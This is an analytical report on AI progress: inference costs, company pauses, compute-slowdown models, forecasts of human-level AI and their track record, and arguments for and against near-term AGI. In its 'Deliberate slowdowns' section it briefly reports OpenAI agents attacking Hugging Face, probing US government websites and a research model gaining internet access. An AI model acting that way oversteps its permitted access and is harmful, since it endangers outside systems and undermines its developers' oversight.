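Whether the investment pays off depends on the cost of running the models as well as training them. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. But the best results have often been very expensive. If Toby Ord is right that extra inference compute has driven most of the recent gains, each new record level of performance will cost more to use than the last.

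OpenAI's preview of o3 shows how both can be true. In December 2024, its best score on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles cost an estimated $4,560 per puzzle, while a person would do one for about $5. If the model's price fell 9x a year, it would match the person's in 3.1 years. If it fell 900x a year, it would take one year.

Epoch AI's figures are therefore good evidence against the claim that expensive abilities stay expensive, but weaker evidence against Ord's argument, which concerns the newest abilities, before their prices have had time to fall. If developers have to keep spending more per answer to set records, companies won't be able to afford each new ability until some time after it appears in test results.

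The supply of inference compute limits how quickly that happens. Todd notes that the price of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026, after years of falling at about that rate. In May, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. By November, the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6x in a year. Raw computing power had grown only 2.6x, so hardware and software had also become better suited to running agents.

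If each year's best model needs ten times as many tokens per task as the last, a task will need 100 times as many after two years. Capacity would have grown only 21-fold, so the world could run about a fifth as many tasks with the newest model. Developers can avoid this by making models more efficient. Meta told investors that its new agent, Muse, takes a great deal of compute to run, and that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. This is Meta's forecast about its own product, but the improvement would be within the range of past price falls.

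### Deliberate slowdowns

Companies can also choose to go slower. OpenAI halted development in July 2026 after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the second pause came after a research model gained limited internet access, and that training restarted on 1 October. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. By November, ARC Prize was listing scores for GPT-6.2.

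Anthropic has announced a longer delay. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would put off pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, to strengthen its safeguards. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that it could be extended. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continue, which will make up for part of the lost time.

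None of this is long enough to show up in the trend. At 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress is 1.7 points, which is less than the uncertainty in one model's score. With task horizons doubling every 3.6 months, models would be able to do tasks about 1.3 times as long after six weeks.

A longer slowdown would need an agreement or a law, because each company fears losing ground to the others. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace, and other major developers supported him (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). In his November essay, Amodei asked for a federal law requiring risk assessments before each new training run and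 letting a regulator block the release of dangerous models. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence.

The US government has so far chosen to oversee AI development without limiting its speed. President Trump agreed with President Xi in September to share information about AI dangers, but said the US would not be "putting on brakes". On 3 December the White House and six companies set dates for carrying out a voluntary accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and set up minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. Those measures might lead to more pauses, but they don't restrict compute or training.

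ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Slower American progress would therefore slow Chinese progress too. The article expects limits on American compute to use up much of the lead, but probably not all of it. The estimates are rough, but they weaken the usual objection to a limit, which is that China would take the lead and a slowdown is therefore pointless unless China agrees to one first.

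### What slower compute growth would do

Whether the cause is money, power or policy, the effect on AI progress depends on where better algorithms come from. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from a simple relation:

growth of time horizon = c × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Here c is a constant, and growth means the yearly rise in the logarithm. Halving the growth of compute therefore turns 5x a year into 5x every two years, or about 2.2x a year.

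If efficiency kept improving at its own pace, which Whitfill and colleagues estimate at 3.5x a year, the horizon's growth would fall to:

(ln 2.24 + ln 3.5) / (ln 5 + ln 3.5) ≈ 0.72 of its old rate

But researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues use the same kind of formula as the feedback model in the previous section, with compute for experiments as the only research input. Efficiency can then grow steadily only if extra compute exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

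growth of efficiency = (λ / β) × growth of experiment compute

If compute grows half as fast, both terms now halve, so the horizon also grows half as fast. The table applies the two cases to the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, starting from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026.

| Case | Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3.6 months | July 2028 |
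| Compute growth halves, efficiency keeps its pace | 5.0 months | March 2029 |
| Compute growth halves, and efficiency growth with it | 7.2 months | April 2030 |

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which only the compute varied. The logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, flattening slightly at the highest levels of compute, and the slopes were similar for both families. The results support a constant c, but the experiment didn't test whether efficiency depends on compute, which is where the last two rows differ.

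The truth is probably between them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that final training runs use only a minority of developers' research compute. Experiments therefore matter a great deal and would suffer in a shortage. But the model leaves out any gain from AI systems that do research, which could choose experiments better or find ones that need less compute. If these systems are a good substitute for compute, even the middle row could be too pessimistic.

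The timing of a slowdown matters as much as its size. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's 2025 spending plans, in which growth slows after about 2028, and found that models would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. They assumed that horizons would double every seven months until the slowdown. At the faster recent pace, models would pass one month in 2027 and a working year in mid-2028, before most of the limits in this section take hold. A compute slowdown at the end of the decade would then mainly delay progress beyond year-long tasks and growth in the 80% horizon, which measures more reliable performance and is further behind.

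## Forecasts of human-level AI and how they have fared

A model that finishes year-long software tasks half the time could still be well short of human-level general AI, which would match skilled people across most intellectual work. People have been forecasting when human-level AI will arrive since before language models could write code. Forecasters each define it differently, and the choice of definition can change the predicted date by decades.

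### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The surveys mainly ask when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines as being achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also ask when all occupations will be fully automatable. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions have stayed nearly identical, so the answers can be compared.

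| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap is hard to justify. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because both questions are about what machines could do. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, notes that the researchers who ran it don't know why the gap is so large, though the wording probably contributes. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of well-defined problems, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons and teachers. Quoting only 2042 leaves out a very different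 answer from the same survey.

The forecast date for machines doing every task moved only two years earlier between 2016 and 2022, then twelve years earlier in the survey after ChatGPT's release. Before that release, some researchers had become more doubtful. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that questioned people from the 2016 survey again, and their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076. The 2019 survey also asked new respondents about a looser definition, machines that can collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks, and they gave 2060.

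AI Impacts published its latest survey results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them. Only about 10% of the 19,874 invitations got a reply, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to.

### Biological anchors

Surveys collect opinions without the reasoning behind them. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate a date from explicit assumptions. Her target was "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The method went roughly like this:

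1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does. Cotra used about 10^15 operations a second.
2. Use biology to guess how much compute it would take to train a comparable model. A low "anchor" is what a brain does while growing up, or 10^15 operations for about 10^9 seconds, which makes 10^24. A very high one, about 10^41, is the computation done by all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Other anchors fall in between.
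3. Give each anchor a weight, which produces a probability distribution for the compute required.
4. Reduce the requirement each year to allow for better algorithms.
5. Project how much compute a developer could afford each year, given the price of chips and willingness to spend.
6. For each year, add up the probability of all the requirements that a developer could afford by then.

Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that automating AI research might be enough to qualify.

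The blogger Scott Alexander later reviewed Cotra's forecast, in a passage quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. He found that it was close on spending and the price of compute, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over six years, the assumed rate gives a 5-fold gain (1.3^6) and the real one a 730-fold gain (3^6). Cotra had relied mainly on a study of one image-recognition task on which the easy improvements had already been made. She had said she was least sure of this input, which turned out to matter most.

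### Metaculus

Anyone can enter and revise forecasts on the website Metaculus. Two of its best-known questions are about when "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system" will arrive.

The first requires a single system that can hold a humanlike conversation, answer reading puzzles and school mathematics questions, and play an old video game. The second requires AI to pass a much harder conversation test and a robot to assemble a model car. A delay in robotics could therefore push back the date for "general AI" even if AI could already do most office work.

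### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed scenario instead of a single date. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding around the start of 2027, then uses AI systems as researchers to reach superintelligence by the end of that year.

The AI 2027 team thought 2027 was the most likely single year for superintelligence to arrive, but their medians were later. Many readers took the scenario as a prediction that it would arrive in 2027. Someone who gives 10% to 2026, 25% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and spreads the rest over later years has a most likely year of 2027 and a median of 2029. At publication, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028, and his colleagues' medians were later. *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

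### The AI Futures Project's model

Kokotajlo's team, now called the AI Futures Project, has since built a mathematical model with its own milestones. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the current version.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI |
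| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The model simulates the growth of effective compute, including AI's contribution to research, and estimates when there will be enough for each milestone. It originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. But nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt that any finite horizon would be right. In August 2026 they added two alternatives to time horizons: AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

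A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up at all, so he assumed that uplift minus 1 would double every five months:

(20 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 19

log2(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. The answer depends heavily on guesses about the present:

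| Current uplift | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as a lower bound, based on METR's follow-up trial with developers. The 3.5-month figure comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, after a correction for an unusually strong model.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him more confident. However, he chose the inputs to each method himself, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the team may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views.

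### A year of revisions

During 2025, most forecasters who expected human-level AI soon moved their dates later. A December 2025 forecasting model put full coding automation three to five years later than the same team's previous model. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also moved its forecast later, because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast.

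The forecast dates moved earlier in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cites METR's new task suite, faster growth in time horizons and the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6 as reasons.

| Forecast date | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
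| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last revision is even larger than it looks because a superhuman researcher is a harder target than an Automated Coder. Lifland was also unsure of his August forecast, giving a one-in-ten chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The largest single reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, Kokotajlo had forecast a less than 4% chance of this happening by November.

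They tried several ways of estimating when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
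| Keep only the simulations in the full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Several of these methods rely on information from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent estimates would be. The February date also comes from a model that had just failed badly. Few of its simulations matched the new evidence, and the ones that did had unusual settings. If the model was wrong because it left something out, those settings may be wrong too. Lifland and his co-authors looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

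### Objections to the November forecast

Karthik Tadepalli, the economist who had been convinced by METR's result, became less comfortable with it over the following weeks. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that experiment compute probably did grow faster than before, because a company will want to give more of it to researchers who become more productive. By one model he cites, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI helped researchers no more than before.

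He also thinks the reported productivity gains are too high. In the same model, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers before giving up its AI. OpenAI's survey, which asked staff what they would give up to keep their agents, implies that AI makes each researcher only about 1.3 times as fast. That would speed up overall progress by just 10 to 12%. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

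His point about compute is a good reason to doubt that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. But if companies bought the extra compute because AI had made researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused some of the acceleration that came from compute. The survey comparison is weaker evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic may have had different gains and the staff were answering a hypothetical question.

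OpenAI's own data also suggest a smaller effect. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. Google's new Gemini models caught up with the leaders in late 2026, which Tadepalli considers evidence that better internal AI doesn't yet give a company a decisive lead.

Another disagreement is about what happens after AI research is automated. Tadepalli argues that METR's evidence has no bearing on whether a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to AI that beats experts in every field, which may require data that is slow to collect. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds the evidence strong for earlier automation of AI research but only moderate for a self-sustaining acceleration afterwards. The forecast for 2027 is therefore better supported for AI research than for all white-collar work.

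### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 made enough specific predictions for its team to check whether events were following the scenario, and how fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, express the result as a pace multiplier, where 1 means progress is on schedule and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, companies reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that valuation after six months, in October, so its pace was about 0.33 times the scenario's (two months divided by six).

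Because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results within each category before averaging across categories. This gave 58% to 66%, which they rounded to 65%. Averaging all 15 directly would have given 75%. By August 2026, with more data, their estimate was 70% to 90%.

The multiplier can be turned into a date. Coding automation comes about 21 months after publication in the scenario, so at a pace of 0.65 it would take:

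21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months

That means late 2027, while a pace of 0.75 gives the summer of 2027. The calculation assumes that the scenario gets the sequence of events right and only the speed wrong.

It also averages measures that differ greatly in importance. Revenue was ahead of schedule in early 2026, but the team's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting point. Nine months later, the team put the same speed-up five months ahead of the scenario because of METR's findings. This swing shows that the speed-up is too poorly measured to support a precise date.

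Many of the scenario's descriptions were also accurate. Agents for personal errands struggled to attract users in 2025, while coding agents became popular. But the race between American companies was closer than predicted, and China did not combine its AI projects by mid-2026.

### Other forecasts that can be checked

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Many of the forecasts come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical questions. The table also includes some of AI 2027's predictions.

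| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (AI 2027) | 85% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (survey of forecasters) | 88% | 81% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, difficult programming problems, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 (most of the panel) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
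| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 (AI 2027) | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were too low, and most of the panel's were even lower. He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he guessed about halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise when ability improves steadily.

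SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case of forecasters expecting too much, with predicted scores of 85% and 88%. But a model that failed the benchmark's flawed tasks could score at most about 84%, so the forecasters misjudged the test as well as the models.

Progress in mathematics surprised people most. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Mathematicians could take years to validate the proof, but by October AI had solved many less famous open problems. When former Google head Eric Schmidt predicted such progress in 2025, the critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

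Other cautious predictions have held up. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. Company leaders were often too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to eighteen. Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is now close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* called this unlikely. The forecast now looks too early, because METR found in November that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

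### What a good record can tell us

Since the MATH forecast of 2021, progress on benchmarks and revenue has mostly been faster than expected. The main exceptions are SWE-bench Verified, company leaders' predictions and the pace predicted in AI 2027. The errors are not independent, because someone who missed the speed-up of 2024 would have been too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons all at once. Forecasters who have since corrected for it could now predict too much progress.

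Good benchmark forecasts also don't show that someone can predict human-level AI. A benchmark gives an answer within a year or two, while no forecast of human-level AI has yet come true. To get from one to the other, a forecaster has to decide what score would be enough, and past scores can't settle that. In April 2026, for example, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With horizons doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by:

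log2(3) × 4 months ≈ 6 months

Conversely, an expert who badly underestimated AI's progress on FrontierMath could still be right that human-level AI is decades away, if the hardest part turns out to be work that nobody can score automatically.

A forecaster's accuracy in one area may not carry over to another, either. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly described chatbots, written-out reasoning, agents and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. But he also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, neither of which happened as described. Political decisions will affect when human-level AI arrives, but the November forecast assumes that nobody slows development substantially rather than predicting those decisions. If governments or companies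 slow it, the forecast for 2027 may never get a clear test.

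## Arguments for and against human-level AI within decades

Most forecasts that put human-level AI close rely on an argument from the trend, which has three premises:

1. Measured ability has grown steadily for years, even as developers changed their methods.
2. The inputs to that growth, such as computing power and money, can keep growing for long enough.
3. Ability on the tasks that researchers measure carries over to the rest of intellectual work.

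If all three premises are true, AI will likely match skilled people at most intellectual work within decades. The first premise has the most support, since scores kept rising when developers moved from making models larger to training them to reason. The second is doubtful after about 2030, when spending can no longer grow at its recent rate. The third is the hardest to test.

People often draw a stronger conclusion from the same trend. The essayist Hanania, who considers AI a normal technology, quotes a critic who says that extrapolating the charts "suggests very short timelines". Hanania responds by citing Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work. The gap Naam found is a serious problem for a forecast of human-level AI in 2027, but it makes little difference to a forecast for the 2040s unless it keeps growing.

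### Whether the curve will flatten

Growth that looks exponential often turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which levels off near a ceiling. This is an objection to the second premise, because growth flattens when something runs out, such as chips, data or ideas.

Suppose a model's time horizon is one hour and doubles every four months, so that it grows eightfold in a year. An exponential curve and an S-curve with a ceiling of K hours can both start this way:

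exponential: h = 8^t

S-curve: h = K / (1 + (K − 1) / 8^t)

Here t is the time in years. The table gives the horizon in hours.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 8 | 64 | 512 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
| S-curve, ceiling of 10,000 hours | 1 | 8 | 64 | 487 | 2,906 | 7,662 |
| S-curve, ceiling of 1,000 hours | 1 | 7.9 | 60 | 339 | 804 | 970 |

After two years the three curves are within 6% of each other, but by year five the highest value is 34 times the lowest. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could tell from such data at year two which curve was right, or whether there was a ceiling.

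*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) tries to identify when AI progress stops accelerating. It fits METR's data with one S-curve for base models and another for reasoning. Growth on the first curve begins to slow just after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and growth on the second was expected to slow in the near future and then plateau. These curves fit the data better than METR's exponential, but they also have more adjustable parameters, which makes a close fit easier. The paper came out in February, and METR's new results that November still showed time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months.

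The best reply to the objection comes from that same two-curve model. Gains from pretraining did slow, but then reasoning training started a new curve. A series of S-curves can add up to a steady trend if developers keep finding a new method before the old one is exhausted. They have done so until now, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that they will do it again.

A ceiling on AI progress would also have to be below human level to defeat the argument. Human brains show that no law of nature rules out human-level intelligence, though a particular method of building AI might still fall short of it.

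A crude rule can estimate how much longer the trend will last. If today is a random moment in the life of a trend that has lasted T years so far, the chance that it lasts at least t more is T / (T + t). A trend that is about eight years old therefore has an 80% chance of lasting two more years and a 44% chance of lasting ten more. The rule leaves out everything known about chips and money, but it suggests that S-curves are a stronger objection to forecasts of human-level AI that need another decade of the trend than to forecasts that need two more years.

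### Work that a computer can't score

Reinforcement learning has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a script can score an attempt in seconds. Much other work is harder to score. Lee points out that goals often change partway through a project, and that people may disagree about whether someone did a task well. If reinforcement learning can't train models to do such work, the third premise fails.

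Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, adds that tasks need to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that developers can run many attempts on identical copies of a situation. Agents have improved more slowly at using websites than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from an online shop. A thousand agents can each practise on their own copy of a program, but a real shop would soon block them from practising on its checkout page. Developers can get around this by building imitation websites, but they can't build a realistic copy of an election, a lawsuit or a new business.

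The delay in scoring each attempt matters as much as the copying. DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model on about 5.3 million attempts. If each attempt took six months to score and a company could run a thousand at once, the same training would take about 2,650 years.

Much depends on whether skills learned on checkable tasks spread to other work. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, from August 2026, says developers have put a lot of effort into this without large gains so far. It describes models that can solve open problems but have worse judgement than an intern in many parts of software engineering. *AI #196*, a newsletter from November, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but it also calls AI models "remarkably bad" at writing.

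In a February interview summarized in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that models already generalize well beyond what developers can check. He gave a 90% chance that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years, but still had some doubts, including about work that is hard to check.

So far, AI's gains on checkable tasks seem to carry over only partly to other tasks. On METR's judgement tasks, for example, AI models clearly improved within a year but produced little useful output. Partial transfer would slow progress without stopping it. If a third of each gain carries over, an improvement that takes three years on checkable tasks takes nine years elsewhere. That delay would be enough to make a forecast of human-level AI by 2027 wrong, but a forecast for the next few decades would fail only if almost none of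 the gains carried over.

AI may also be able to solve this problem itself. Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, but an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new method trains better models, which it can test. AI could therefore become excellent at AI research without good judgement elsewhere, and use that skill to invent methods that learn from slow feedback.

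A reader named Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is choosing a measure that models can't game. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered that good measures already exist, such as the loss on unseen text or how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. Past experience supports Wu's objection. Since 2020, loss has only loosely predicted useful skills. Models also mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 within months, but that didn't make them able to do most jobs, and Patel himself says GPT-6 can't do the job of his video editor.

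Lambert (2026) takes a middle position in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects models to be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years, which would make experiments much easier to run. But he doesn't expect this to make the models dramatically different in nature, because a shortage of good ideas would then limit progress.

### Abilities that models lack

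People get better at a job by doing it, and they can often learn something new from a few examples. Benchmarks rarely test either ability, so a model can score well without having either. This is another way the third premise could fail.

A language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers don't keep training the model on each day's work because new training overwrites what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. As of August, according to *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, agents still relied on notes in text files, and their software determined when to insert them.

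AI models learn far less efficiently from examples than people do. Patel estimates in *The sample efficiency black hole* that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has seen 100,000 times as much, and some models may have seen ten times more than that. He argues that evolution doesn't easily explain the difference, because the human genome is only about 3 gigabytes, far too small to store a trained model.

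Larger models need less text, but the Chinchilla formula limits how much this can help. With the best split of compute, the penalties for limited size and limited text are about equal. An infinitely large model would have no size penalty, so it could reach the same loss with twice the text penalty. With an exponent of about 0.3 for text, the saving is:

2^(1 / 0.3) ≈ 10

Even an infinitely large model would therefore need a tenth of the text, which is still thousands of times more than a person gets. Closing the gap would take a different method. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this problem very fundamental.

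One reply is that the inefficiency may not matter, because a developer can train a model once and then use it in billions of sessions. That makes it worthwhile to give the model far more training than any school could give a student. This argument holds for common tasks, but not for those with few examples to train on.

Another reply is that a model can learn within a session from the text it is given. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, six months on the job comes to about two million words, which a model could perhaps take in at once. But models tend to perform worse with very long texts, and they lose what they learned when the session ends. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expects AI to move towards systems that learn continually from experience, as people and animals do. Amodei said in the February interview that this probably doesn't matter, because learning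 within a session falls somewhere between human short-term and long-term memory.

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought human-level AI was a decade away. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he called the period ahead the "decade of agents" and compared current agents to interns who mostly can't do the work yet. In December, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that his profession was "being dramatically refactored", in a post that Twyman quotes in *Daily AI Report from D.C*. He had clearly revised his view of coding agents, but he didn't withdraw his ten-year estimate in the post, and that estimate already put human-level AI well within decades.

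Patel's forecast has moved further. Patel (2025) called continual learning a huge bottleneck in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. That December, he was still "moderately bearish in the short term" but "explosively bullish in the long term" in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. In November 2026 he wrote that he now expected superintelligence by 2030. He still thinks models are worse than people at almost everything, but he now expects automated AI research to find the missing methods quickly. His new date therefore depends on the strength of the feedback loop in AI research, and is not evidence that models have gained the abilities they lacked.

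### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, argues that the way language models write dooms their longer answers. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that at an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens. At 0.1%, it halves about every 700. In posts reproduced on the page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepts that training can reduce the error rate but says it can't eliminate the problem. If he is right, extra compute would never be enough for very long work, which casts doubt on the second premise.

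The algebra is correct, but it doesn't rule out the trend even if the argument's assumptions hold. The task length at which success falls to 50% is about 0.69 / e, where e is the error rate, so halving e doubles that length. If developers halve e every few months, task length grows exponentially.

The formula also assumes that every token is equally risky, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers from one. LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) drops the first assumption and argues that a few key tokens carry most of the risk. Suppose 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a 1% error rate, and the others each have a rate of 0.001%. The whole answer is then correct 81% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate.

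Error correction changes the formula more. If an agent finds and repairs a share s of its mistakes, for example by running tests, then:

P(correct) = (1 − e(1 − s))^n

This has the same shape as before, with a much smaller error rate. Miranda suggests a different model, in which an agent that has gone off track has a chance r of getting back at each step. The probability that it is on track after n steps is:

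P(on track) = r / (e + r) + (e / (e + r)) × (1 − e − r)^n

The second term shrinks towards zero but the first doesn't, so the success rate levels off instead of falling to zero. The table uses an error rate of 1% per step.

| Steps | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0 |
| 99% of errors repaired | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 10% chance of recovery at each step | 94% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

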